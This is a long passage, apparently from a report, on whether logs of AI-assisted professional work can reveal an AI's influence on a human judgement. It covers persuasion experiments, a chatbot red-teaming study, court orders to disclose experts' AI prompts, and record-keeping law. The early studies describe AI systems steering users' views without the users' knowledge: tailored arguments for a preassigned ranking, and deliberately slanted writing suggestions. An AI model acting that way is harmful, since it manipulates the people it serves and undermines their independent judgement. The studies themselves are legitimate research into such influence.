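Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied influence directly. They had 240 people rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it also tailored its arguments to their background and values, without changing the evidence or recommendation. In that half, 59% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% of the others.

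The people who received tailored arguments also reported feeling more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy. The reviewer should therefore ask the accountant whether the memo influenced her rather than whether she trusted the assistant. Raees and Papangelis likewise warn that measures of trust are a poor guide to how people rely on AI.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

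An assistant that helps write the advice can influence its user in a less obvious way. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the others saw text suggested by GPT-3, a model OpenAI has long since replaced. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad, and had not told the writers.

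Each version of the assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence in the post favoured its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The negative assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions supported their opinion, and 30% said so when they opposed it. About 34% said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument when it supported their opinion, compared with about 20% when it opposed it.

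The experiment is weaker evidence that people missed the assistant's effect on themselves. A shift of ten percentage points could mean that only ten people in every hundred changed their answer, so many of those who denied any influence may have been right. Jakesch and colleagues couldn't check this because they hadn't asked for people's opinions before the task, worried that people who had stated an opinion would stick to it.

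Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, examined how this influence might work. They analysed 1,291 of the earlier writing sessions and interviewed 19 new writers as each watched a replay of their own session. Many of the writers had been forming a thought when a suggestion appeared, and stopped to decide whether they agreed with the suggestion. They felt in control because they could always reject or edit the text. One said that the assistant hadn't influenced the writing, because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

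Rejected suggestions could still affect the writing, for example when people wrote a counterargument. In the earlier sessions, people who had seen a suggestion on a topic had 65% higher odds of writing about it in their own words. Bhat and colleagues note that their findings aren't strictly causal. The assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone who was already writing about cyberbullying would have received more suggestions about it.

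The replays also helped some writers see what had happened. One who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media saw that the suggestions had kept raising fake news, mental health and harassment. A detailed log could help the accountant in the same way, if the reviewer went through it with her soon after she finished the memo.

The final wording is not a reliable guide to a professional's opinion either. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI found the writers more opinionated when they had used it. The writers objected to many of the false impressions the AI created, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. If the assistant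 drafts "we have no significant doubt about the company's future" and the accountant leaves it in, she may have been less certain than the sentence suggests.

### What clicks and eye movements reveal

Hospitals' electronic health records already log which parts of a patient's file each professional opened and when. George Hripcsak and colleagues used these logs at one American teaching hospital in 2011. They found that nobody ever read 16% of the clinical notes, and that 38% of nurses' notes went unread by anyone but their authors.

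A log is most informative when it shows that a document wasn't opened. If the accountant never opened the bank's letter, its wording can't have reassured her, except through the memo or a colleague. If she did open it, the log is much less informative. *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?*, a 2014 study by Paul Brown and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of ten hospital doctors as they read three notes. The doctors spent the most time on the previous doctor's assessment and plan, and passed quickly over the drugs, vital signs and laboratory results. An access log would have shown that they opened each note, but not which sections they read closely.

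Even an eye tracker can't establish that someone noticed what they looked at. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for small lumps. In the last scan, they hid a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average lump. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists had no reason to look for a gorilla, whereas the accountant should be looking for signs of default. But if she opened a long letter only to check the overdraft date, she could miss a warning in the next paragraph.

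How long a document was open can rule out careful reading, but it can't prove it. If the letter is 1,500 words long and the accountant had it open for 40 seconds, she could have read only about 170 words at 250 words a minute. If she had it open for six minutes, she had time to read all of it, but she may have been doing something else.

Click logs have the same weakness. Two of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they had come to trust the assistant after a few sentences, and one had started to accept suggestions without reading them to the end. The log contained the same kind of entry whether or not the writer had read the suggestion.

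Even if the accountant read and understood the letter, these records would not show how much it influenced her decision. She may have considered it decisive or dismissed it as a routine letter from a bank.

### Auditors who accept an AI's findings

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied how people audited one AI system with help from another. The 71 auditors were students at an American university, and most had never done such work. They had 12 minutes to make a shopping chatbot misbehave without AI help and 12 minutes to do so with it, in either order. The AI tools suggested messages to send, pointed out possible faults in the chatbot's replies and drafted the auditor's report.

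| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that the auditor judged successful | 4% | 16% |
| Replies that the auditor rated a high or critical risk | 14% | 43% |
| Typical length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The tools flagged a fault in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges. In 96% of these, the auditor's final record listed the fault in the same category as the tool had. The auditors submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

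The 96% may be weak evidence, either way, of whether the auditors were thinking for themselves. They counted only 51 of the 310 assisted messages as successful, so they can have counted at most 51 of the 275 flagged exchanges as successes. They seem to have disagreed with the tool about most of what it flagged and left its category in the record anyway. One auditor did say that he or she hadn't spent much time thinking about the reports when working with the AI.

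The higher success rate is also ambiguous. Nobody outside the study checked whether the chatbot's replies were faulty, so the tools may have helped auditors find more faults or led them to call more replies faulty. Park and colleagues suggest recording which parts of an audit an AI generated and what the auditor accepted or changed. That record would identify the 150 unedited reports, but it wouldn't show which of them an auditor had read carefully and agreed with.

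### From the average accountant to one accountant

An experiment can avoid the problems of memory and attention by comparing what people conclude. Suppose a researcher gives 200 accountants the same company's documents and gives a random half of the accountants the assistant's summary as well. If 55% of those without the summary doubt that the company will survive, compared with 40% of those with it, the summary has lowered the share of doubters by 15 percentage points on average.

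The reviewer wants to know how likely it is that one accountant, who saw the summary and had no doubts, would have had doubts without it.

Imagine knowing what each of 100 accountants would conclude both with the summary and without it. They would fall into four groups:

- *a* accountants would have doubts either way;
- *b* would have doubts only without the summary, because it reassures them;
- *c* would have doubts only with the summary, because it alarms them;
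- *d* would have no doubts either way.

Because the researcher assigned the summaries at random, the results should apply to both halves of the experiment:

- without the summary, 55 have doubts, so a + b = 55;
- with the summary, 40 have doubts, so a + c = 40;
- with the summary, the other 60 have no doubts, so b + d = 60.

The accountant is one of these 60 people. Without the summary, *b* of them would have had doubts, so the chance that she would have had doubts is *b* / 60.

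Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b − c = 15. Since *c* can't be negative, *b* must be at least 15. And since *a* can't be negative, the first equation means that *b* can't be more than 55. The chance therefore lies between

15 / 60 = 25% and 55 / 60 ≈ 92%.

Both extremes fit the experiment perfectly:

| Group | Lowest possible *b* | Highest possible *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts either way (*a*) | 40 | 0 |
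| Reassured by the summary (*b*) | 15 | 55 |
| Alarmed by the summary (*c*) | 0 | 40 |
| No doubts either way (*d*) | 45 | 5 |
| Doubts without the summary (*a* + *b*) | 55 | 55 |
| Doubts with the summary (*a* + *c*) | 40 | 40 |

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out general limits of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). A bigger experiment would make the 55% and 40% more precise, but it would not narrow the range between the limits. The added precision is still worth having, because with 100 accountants in each half, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point effect runs from about 1 to 29 points.

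A court couldn't use the experiment to decide whether the accountant would more likely than not have had doubts without the summary, because 50% lies well inside the range. An experiment that found no average effect wouldn't settle the question either, since the summary might have reassured some accountants and alarmed just as many others.

The same reasoning applies to Jakesch and colleagues' results. Of the people who used the positive assistant and then said social media was good for society, at least 10 in 45 (22%) would not have said so otherwise, and the true figure could be as high as 100%.

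### Narrowing the range

One way to narrow the range is to assume that the summary never alarms anyone. Then *c* is 0, *b* is 15 and the chance is exactly 25%. This is a strong assumption, because a summary that mentioned the largest customer's contract could alarm an accountant who would have missed it in the file. The experiment can't prove the assumption, but it could disprove it if some identifiable kind of accountant had more doubts with the summary than without it.

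More information about the accountants can help without any such assumption. Suppose half of them have previously worked on a company that failed, and the results for the two halves are very different:

| Experience | Doubts without summary | Doubts with summary | Chance that someone with no doubts after the summary would have had them without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has worked on a failed company | 90% | 70% | 67% to 100% |
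| Has not | 20% | 10% | 11% to 22% |

The overall rates are still 55% and 40%. In the experienced half, 30 in 100 have no doubts with the summary, and at least 20 of these, possibly all 30, would have had doubts without it. In the other half, 90 in 100 have no doubts with the summary, and between 10 and 20 of them would have had doubts without it. The reviewer could therefore say that the summary probably made a difference to the accountant's conclusion if she had worked on a failed company before, and probably made no difference if she had not.

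Few real characteristics would divide accountants so neatly. A written initial judgement would probably work better than career history, provided everyone in the experiment wrote one. It still wouldn't show what an accountant would have concluded without a summary, because she would have gone on reading the documents after forming her first impression and might have ended up more or less confident.

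A firm could also withhold the summary from one accountant on a random half of her files. After a few years, it would know how summaries generally affected her conclusions, rather than those of accountants as a whole. But for any one file, it would still have seen only what she concluded with the summary or what she concluded without it, not both.

### Influences outside the log

So far, this section has considered only whether an accountant saw the summary, but the assistant can also influence her indirectly. A partner might remark over lunch that this bank always renews its overdrafts. If the partner got that from another of the assistant's memos, the assistant would have influenced the accountant without leaving any trace in her session.

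Earlier sessions with an AI can also affect a person's later judgements. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They did so about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. The AI was biased, and over 300 rounds, working with it made people's initial judgements more biased, even though they made each one before seeing the AI's answer for that round.

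Judging faces is very different from judging a company's prospects, but an accountant who has read the assistant's optimistic memos for two years may have become more optimistic herself. The view she writes down before opening the next memo would then already reflect some of the assistant's influence. A reviewer with only the log of that session would mistake that view for her independent opinion.

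Habits can form much faster than that. Some of Park and colleagues' auditors said that after using a few of the AI's messages, they had begun writing their own in a similar style. The messages auditors wrote themselves worked 13% of the time in sessions where the AI was available and 4% in sessions where it wasn't. The auditors chose when to write their own, so this comparison can't show that they learned from the tool. But if they did, someone who sorted the messages into "human" and "AI" would have credited the AI's ideas to the auditors.

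### Reviewing the judgement after the company has failed

The reviewer is biased too, because she usually starts work after something has gone wrong. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four outcomes. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Others, who were told that the British had won and then judged from the same passage how likely each outcome had been, gave it 57%.

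Hindsight also affects people's memory of their own opinions. That year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported on students who had been asked, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, to estimate the chances of various events. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened. An accountant whose client has failed may similarly remember doubts she never had and blame the memo for dispelling them.

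The severity of a patient's injury can influence how professional reviewers judge the care. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases in which patients were harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

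A fuller record can make hindsight bias worse, because it gives the reviewer more to reinterpret. Once the reviewer knows that the bank called in the loan, the 40 seconds the accountant spent on its letter look careless. If the bank had renewed the overdraft, the same 40 seconds would look like a sensible use of time.

A firm could reduce the bias by hiding the outcome from the reviewer. It could mix the accountant's file with those of nine similar companies that survived, and ask someone at another office to judge all ten. That reviewer would have to see each file as it stood on the day the accountant signed, with the bank's default notice still among the 9,800 documents the search had set aside.

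## Who can demand the record, and does keeping it change the advice?

Other readers of the accountant's file will probably be less friendly than a colleague at another office. If the company fails, its creditors may sue her, and their lawyers will want the file and any record of what the assistant did. A regulator or prosecutor may ask for it too. An accountant who expects such readers may type different questions or use a different tool, and the record would then be a worse guide to how she formed her judgement.

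### An expert who couldn't recall his prompts

*Matter of Weber*, decided in New York in October 2024, shows what can happen when nobody keeps a record. A beneficiary of a family trust accused the trustee of keeping a Bahamas property she should have sold. The beneficiary's expert estimated what the trust would have earned had she sold it and invested the money, and he checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot. In court, he couldn't remember what he had typed, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. Nobody could say whether its figures allowed for fees or tax.

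Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The highest was about 0.3% above the lowest, but the judge thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should first hold a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method.

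The missing prompt mattered less here because anyone could redo the sum from the fund's published prices. A search through thousands of documents is much harder to check without knowing what the searcher asked for.

### The prompts that narrowed Shell's documents

In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a federal case in Connecticut, the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, accuses Shell and other companies of failing to prepare a fuel terminal in New Haven for rising seas and stronger storms. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to give evidence on what Shell's internal documents show about its knowledge of the risks. She and a research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's models on a private Microsoft server as what she called a "sieve" to pick out the documents worth reading.

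*Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* (Clark, 2026) reports that Shell wanted the prompts, arguing that without them it couldn't properly cross-examine Oreskes about how the AI had affected her opinions. CLF answered that the AI had only narrowed the set of documents and had played no part in those opinions. It said Oreskes had read every document the AI picked out and that no AI had written any of her report.

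CLF's answer is reassuring about the documents Oreskes read, but not about those the AI filtered out. She was in much the same position as the accountant with her twelve correct citations. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that CLF also declined to list the documents it had made available to the AI. That list would have been the candidate set.

On 18 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish, who handles preliminary disputes in the case, ordered CLF to disclose the prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) describes the three objections he rejected.

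CLF first argued that the prompts fell outside discovery, the American process in which each side in a lawsuit gets evidence from the other. Farrish replied that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery", and that the way Oreskes had cut Shell's documents down to a workable set was part of her methodology.

CLF then relied on an agreement between the parties that protected experts' notes, drafts and communications, saying that prompts were a kind of note. Farrish held that an agreement must be "quite clear" before it can block evidence that would otherwise be relevant, and this 2024 agreement didn't mention AI.

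Finally, CLF said it had nothing left to hand over, because Oreskes had used "search terms" rather than prompts and it had already disclosed those terms. A court normally accepts such a statement, but Kaurov had used the word "prompt" in a sworn declaration, which gave Shell a solid reason to doubt it.

ACEDS's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) explains that someone who filters documents with a language model has to send it a prompt, which is an instruction such as to decide whether each document discusses sea-level rise. The search term is only one part of that prompt. "Find documents on sea-level rise" and "find documents showing that Shell hid what it knew about sea-level rise" share a search term but could select very different sets of documents.

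Farrish didn't determine that any prompts had survived. Kaurov had declared that he kept no complete log of prompts and outputs. The order therefore let CLF swear that a diligent search had found nothing, with penalties possible if that later proved untrue.

CLF challenged the order, and on 3 June the district judge, Vernon Oliver, put it on hold. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes CLF's new arguments that Farrish had applied the broad test for discovery instead of the narrower rules on what experts must disclose, and that Shell had never made a formal request. Shell replied that AI was "not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026).

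Judge Oliver rejected all of CLF's objections in November 2026. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that he added a second reason for the order. Under the federal rules, an expert's report must give the basis for each opinion, and he held that prompts used to choose which documents the expert reads are part of that basis. On this reasoning, an expert would have to disclose them with the report, before anyone asks. CLF has until 18 December to comply.

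If it can produce only a sworn statement that nothing survives, the argument may turn to whether it should have kept the prompts. Shell's original motion, listed in the Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co*, had asked for penalties over unpreserved evidence as an alternative. If prompts do turn up, Shell could run them on the documents, all of which it already has, and see which ones the AI tool filtered out, provided the same models were still available. The accountant's creditors could not do this, at least at first.

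### What a prompt can reveal

A Texas case shows why opponents want an expert's prompts. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, describes a $61 million lawsuit that victims of a factory explosion brought against the manufacturer 3M and others. The explosion killed three people. 3M's expert prepared his report with ChatGPT, which he asked to show how 3M was 0% at fault "for the explosion at Watson Grinding", according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. The victims' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of the report.

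Comparing the report with its sources would not have revealed that instruction. But the prompt doesn't show how the expert reached his opinion. He might have studied the evidence for weeks, concluded that 3M was blameless and then asked ChatGPT to help him argue it. To find out, the court would need a record of what he thought before he opened ChatGPT.

### Lawyers, clients and experts

American law has two main protections that can let people withhold their AI sessions. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients for legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation, and it protects the lawyer's thinking most strongly.

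Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) describes how courts have applied these rules to AI. In cases against OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, courts treated prompts that lawyers had written for their investigations as work product because the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case.

In February 2026, two courts reached different results for people who had used AI without a lawyer's direction. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant who had a lawyer used a public AI service to create 31 documents. The judge ruled that none of them were protected because the service wasn't a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed it to share data with others, including the authorities, and the documents didn't reflect his lawyer's strategy.

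In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself in an employment case had used AI to prepare it. The court protected her material as work product. It held that she didn't forfeit the protection by giving the material to an AI tool, because work product loses protection only when it is disclosed to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one, and AI programs are "tools, not persons".

Experts are different from lawyers because a court relies on an expert's judgement as evidence. A judge can assess a lawyer's argument against the law and the facts without knowing how the lawyer came up with it. But the judge and jury can't fully check an expert's opinion for themselves, so the other side is entitled to test the method behind it. The federal rules protect an expert's draft reports and most of the expert's communications with the lawyers, but Judge Oliver decided that this protection doesn't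 cover the prompts that select the evidence.

The accountant has less protection than a lawyer even if she never gives evidence. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the US Supreme Court refused to shield an auditor's working papers from the tax authorities. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court held, in a case brought by Prudential, that legal advice privilege doesn't cover accountants' advice on tax law. If the company's creditors sue, they can probably obtain the record of her session with the assistant unless she held it to prepare for litigation.

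### Who already has to keep a record

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that requires AI systems to keep logs. Under Article 12, developers must build "high-risk" systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

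The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers tools that score individuals' creditworthiness, help decide who gets public benefits, or help judges research facts and law. It doesn't cover tools that help an accountant assess a company, a solicitor research a case or an adviser choose investments. A doctor's literature-search tool is also likely to fall outside the Act's logging rules unless it counts as a medical device. Even for high-risk systems, the Act sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the logs must identify the database searched. So a benefits office could keep a lawful log that names none of the documents its tool left out.

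Six months would also be too short for the accountant's case. Her memo covers the next twelve months, so the company could fail in month eleven, after the firm had deleted the log in month seven.

Financial firms must keep their records for longer, but most of the rules predate AI assistants and concern communications and advice:

| Who must keep records | What they must keep | Usual minimum period |
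|---|---|---|
| US investment advisers | Written communications about recommendations and advice | 5 years |
| US brokers | Communications about their business | 3 years |
| UK investment firms | Enough to let the regulator check that they followed its rules | 5 years |
| UK advisers on pension transfers | Records of whether the advice was suitable | Indefinitely |

An adviser who emails a client an AI-drafted recommendation must keep the email. It is less clear that a question typed into a search tool counts as a "communication", and none of these rules specifically requires a list of the documents the search left out. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, suggests in its 2026 oversight report that firms consider keeping logs of prompts and outputs, but the suggestion isn't a new rule.

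Auditors of American public companies must keep their working papers for seven years. They must also record any information they have identified on significant matters that contradicts their final conclusions. A rule like this would nearly fit the accountant's case, but it covers only information that has been identified. She never identified the bank's default notice, so she would have had nothing to record.

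Prosecutors may put more pressure on companies than these rules do. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US Attorney General told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI systems did and what people told them to do. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors should also ask whether it was reasonable to choose "zero data retention", which means the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. The memo creates no new legal duty, but it gives a company that may one day want credit for good controls a reason to keep logs, even though the same logs could help someone sue it.

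### Does being accountable make people more careful?

Supporters of recording hope that people will do better work if they may have to explain it, and there is some evidence for this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with a computerised aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. They were less likely to miss events that the aid failed to report, the kind of mistake the accountant made with the default notice.

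The effect of accountability depends heavily on its kind. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they must explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and which cares about accuracy and about how they reached their decision. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift towards it. People who have already committed to a position tend to spend their effort defending it.

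A routine review by the accountant's firm could meet most of these conditions, but a lawsuit meets very few. The creditors' lawyers will care mainly that the company failed, and she can guess that they would have preferred a gloomier memo. If she writes mostly with them in mind, she may add warnings to every memo, even those about healthy companies. This is a prediction from the research, as neither work studied accountants using AI.

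### Writing for the file

People change what they write when others can read it. In a 2012 study by Tom Delbanco and colleagues, 105 American primary care doctors let patients read their notes online. Depending on the site, 3% to 36% of the doctors said they had changed the content of their notes, and up to 21% said they took longer to write them. Some changes may have been improvements, such as plainer language. But a later reader would have been wrong to treat those notes as a private record of the doctor's thinking.

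American lawyers faced a similar problem with expert witnesses. Until 2010, many courts let opponents see an expert's drafts and correspondence with the lawyers. The committee that changed the federal rules said it had repeatedly heard that lawyers had become guarded with their experts, and that experts were avoiding discovery in ways that interfered with their work. It also heard that some lawyers hired two sets of experts, one to consult freely and one to testify. The committee relied on lawyers' accounts rather than measurements, and lawyers had an interest in keeping their drafts private. Still, the rules now protect those drafts because so many people had found ways around disclosure.

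Professionals could stage their prompts in the same way. The 3M expert presumably didn't expect a jury to hear his. An expert who has read about that case might type "Assess the causes of the explosion impartially" into the recorded tool after asking a less impartial question on a phone. The tool's log would be complete and authentic, but it would make the work look more neutral than it was. Nobody seems to have measured how often professionals do this, so for now this is only a plausible argument.

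There is better evidence that business moves to unrecorded channels. Between 2021 and 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, fined more than 100 firms over $2 billion in total for failing to keep staff messages, many of them sent through personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp. The fines don't show that people switched to these apps to avoid a record, as many probably just found them convenient. Whatever her reason, if the accountant does her real thinking with a chatbot on her own phone, an auditor won't find it in the firm's log, even if every entry is hashed.

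A firm can reduce this risk by making the recorded assistant at least as good as the one on her phone. It can also promise not to use the log to judge her speed or search her first drafts for embarrassing remarks. But a court could still order the firm to hand over those drafts.

### When the record contains a warning

A log can also affect which advice a professional dares to reject. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The share who sided with the patient was:

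| What the jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Jurors were much more likely to blame the radiologist for overruling an AI warning, but an AI that had made the same mistake reduced the blame little or not at all. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms weakened the warning's effect, most clearly for the brain bleed. A record that includes an AI's warnings should therefore also include its error rate, because otherwise almost any disagreement with the AI will look reckless.

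In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's choice of treatment. Doctors who followed an AI's recommendation of standard care faced a lower risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. Rejecting an unusual recommendation in favour of standard care gave no similar protection.

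These experiments asked members of the public to judge short descriptions, without a real trial or discussion among jurors. They also didn't measure whether fear of being sued changes doctors' decisions. But they suggest what a cautious professional might learn from a few well-publicised cases. If the assistant puts the chance of failure at 80% and the accountant disagrees for good reasons, her safest course may still be to adopt its view. If the company failed, her initial judgement of 30% would be on file as evidence against her.

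### Clients' secrets and the cost of keeping them

A detailed log creates another copy of whatever the assistant searched, and the accountant may have no right to keep one. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a man defending himself in a trademark case gave an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files on his own computer. He argued that he had never uploaded them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission under a protective order* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 a Kansas magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files to it. He had broken the court's confidentiality order because he hadn't first certified in writing the safeguards on security, access and deletion that the order required.

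Such orders can conflict with the demand for full records. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado case, the court required any AI provider that handled confidential evidence to delete it on request, according to Arnold & Porter. An expert under a similar order may have to keep her prompts, because they are part of her method, while making sure that the text the AI retrieved is deleted. She could do both by logging each document's name and hash but not its contents, as long as someone else keeps the documents.

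European and UK data protection law adds further limits. Organisations should hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. The company's 10,000 documents will include emails about employees' illnesses, pay and disputes, most of which have nothing to do with the bank. People named in the log can generally ask for a copy of their own data. A firm could reasonably argue that it needs a list of the excluded documents in case someone challenges the advice. It would be harder to justify keeping the full text of every employee's emails for six years, or recording everything the accountant types in case it proves useful.

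Storage costs very little. At about four characters to a token, the text of the entire file would take up roughly 600 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The main expense is paying people to read what the firm has kept. If the firm writes 500 such memos a year and a reviewer spends two hours on each log, the reviews will take 1,000 hours, more than half of one person's working year. If the firm keeps all 500 logs but reviews only those for the ten memos whose companies fail, the reviews will take 20 hours.

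The firm has less control over this cost in a lawsuit, because its lawyers may have to read the log before handing it over, to remove privileged material and other clients' secrets. AI may make that review cheaper. In the small *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who gave prices for both AI review and review by on-site lawyers put AI in a lower price band per document. But the firm would then rely on a second AI tool to decide which parts of the first tool's log to disclose, and it would need to test that tool for omissions too.

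### Keeping the record but limiting who can use it

Aviation compromises by recording airline pilots' voices but restricting access to the recordings. Investigators need them to learn what happened before a crash, but American law bars the investigators from publishing them. People suing over a crash can obtain a recording only if a judge examines it in private and decides they can't have a fair trial without it. Pilots know they are being recorded, but also that nobody can browse through their conversations for other purposes.

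A similar rule for AI logs could disclose some parts and protect others. Creditors could automatically receive the list of files, the search wording and the ranking, which show how the firm selected its evidence. The accountant's initial judgement and working notes would stay private unless a judge decided that the case couldn't be tried fairly without them. She would then have less reason to write her first view for a hostile reader. But creditors who had lost their money might object that they couldn't see the page on which she wrote "check for any letters about a breach".
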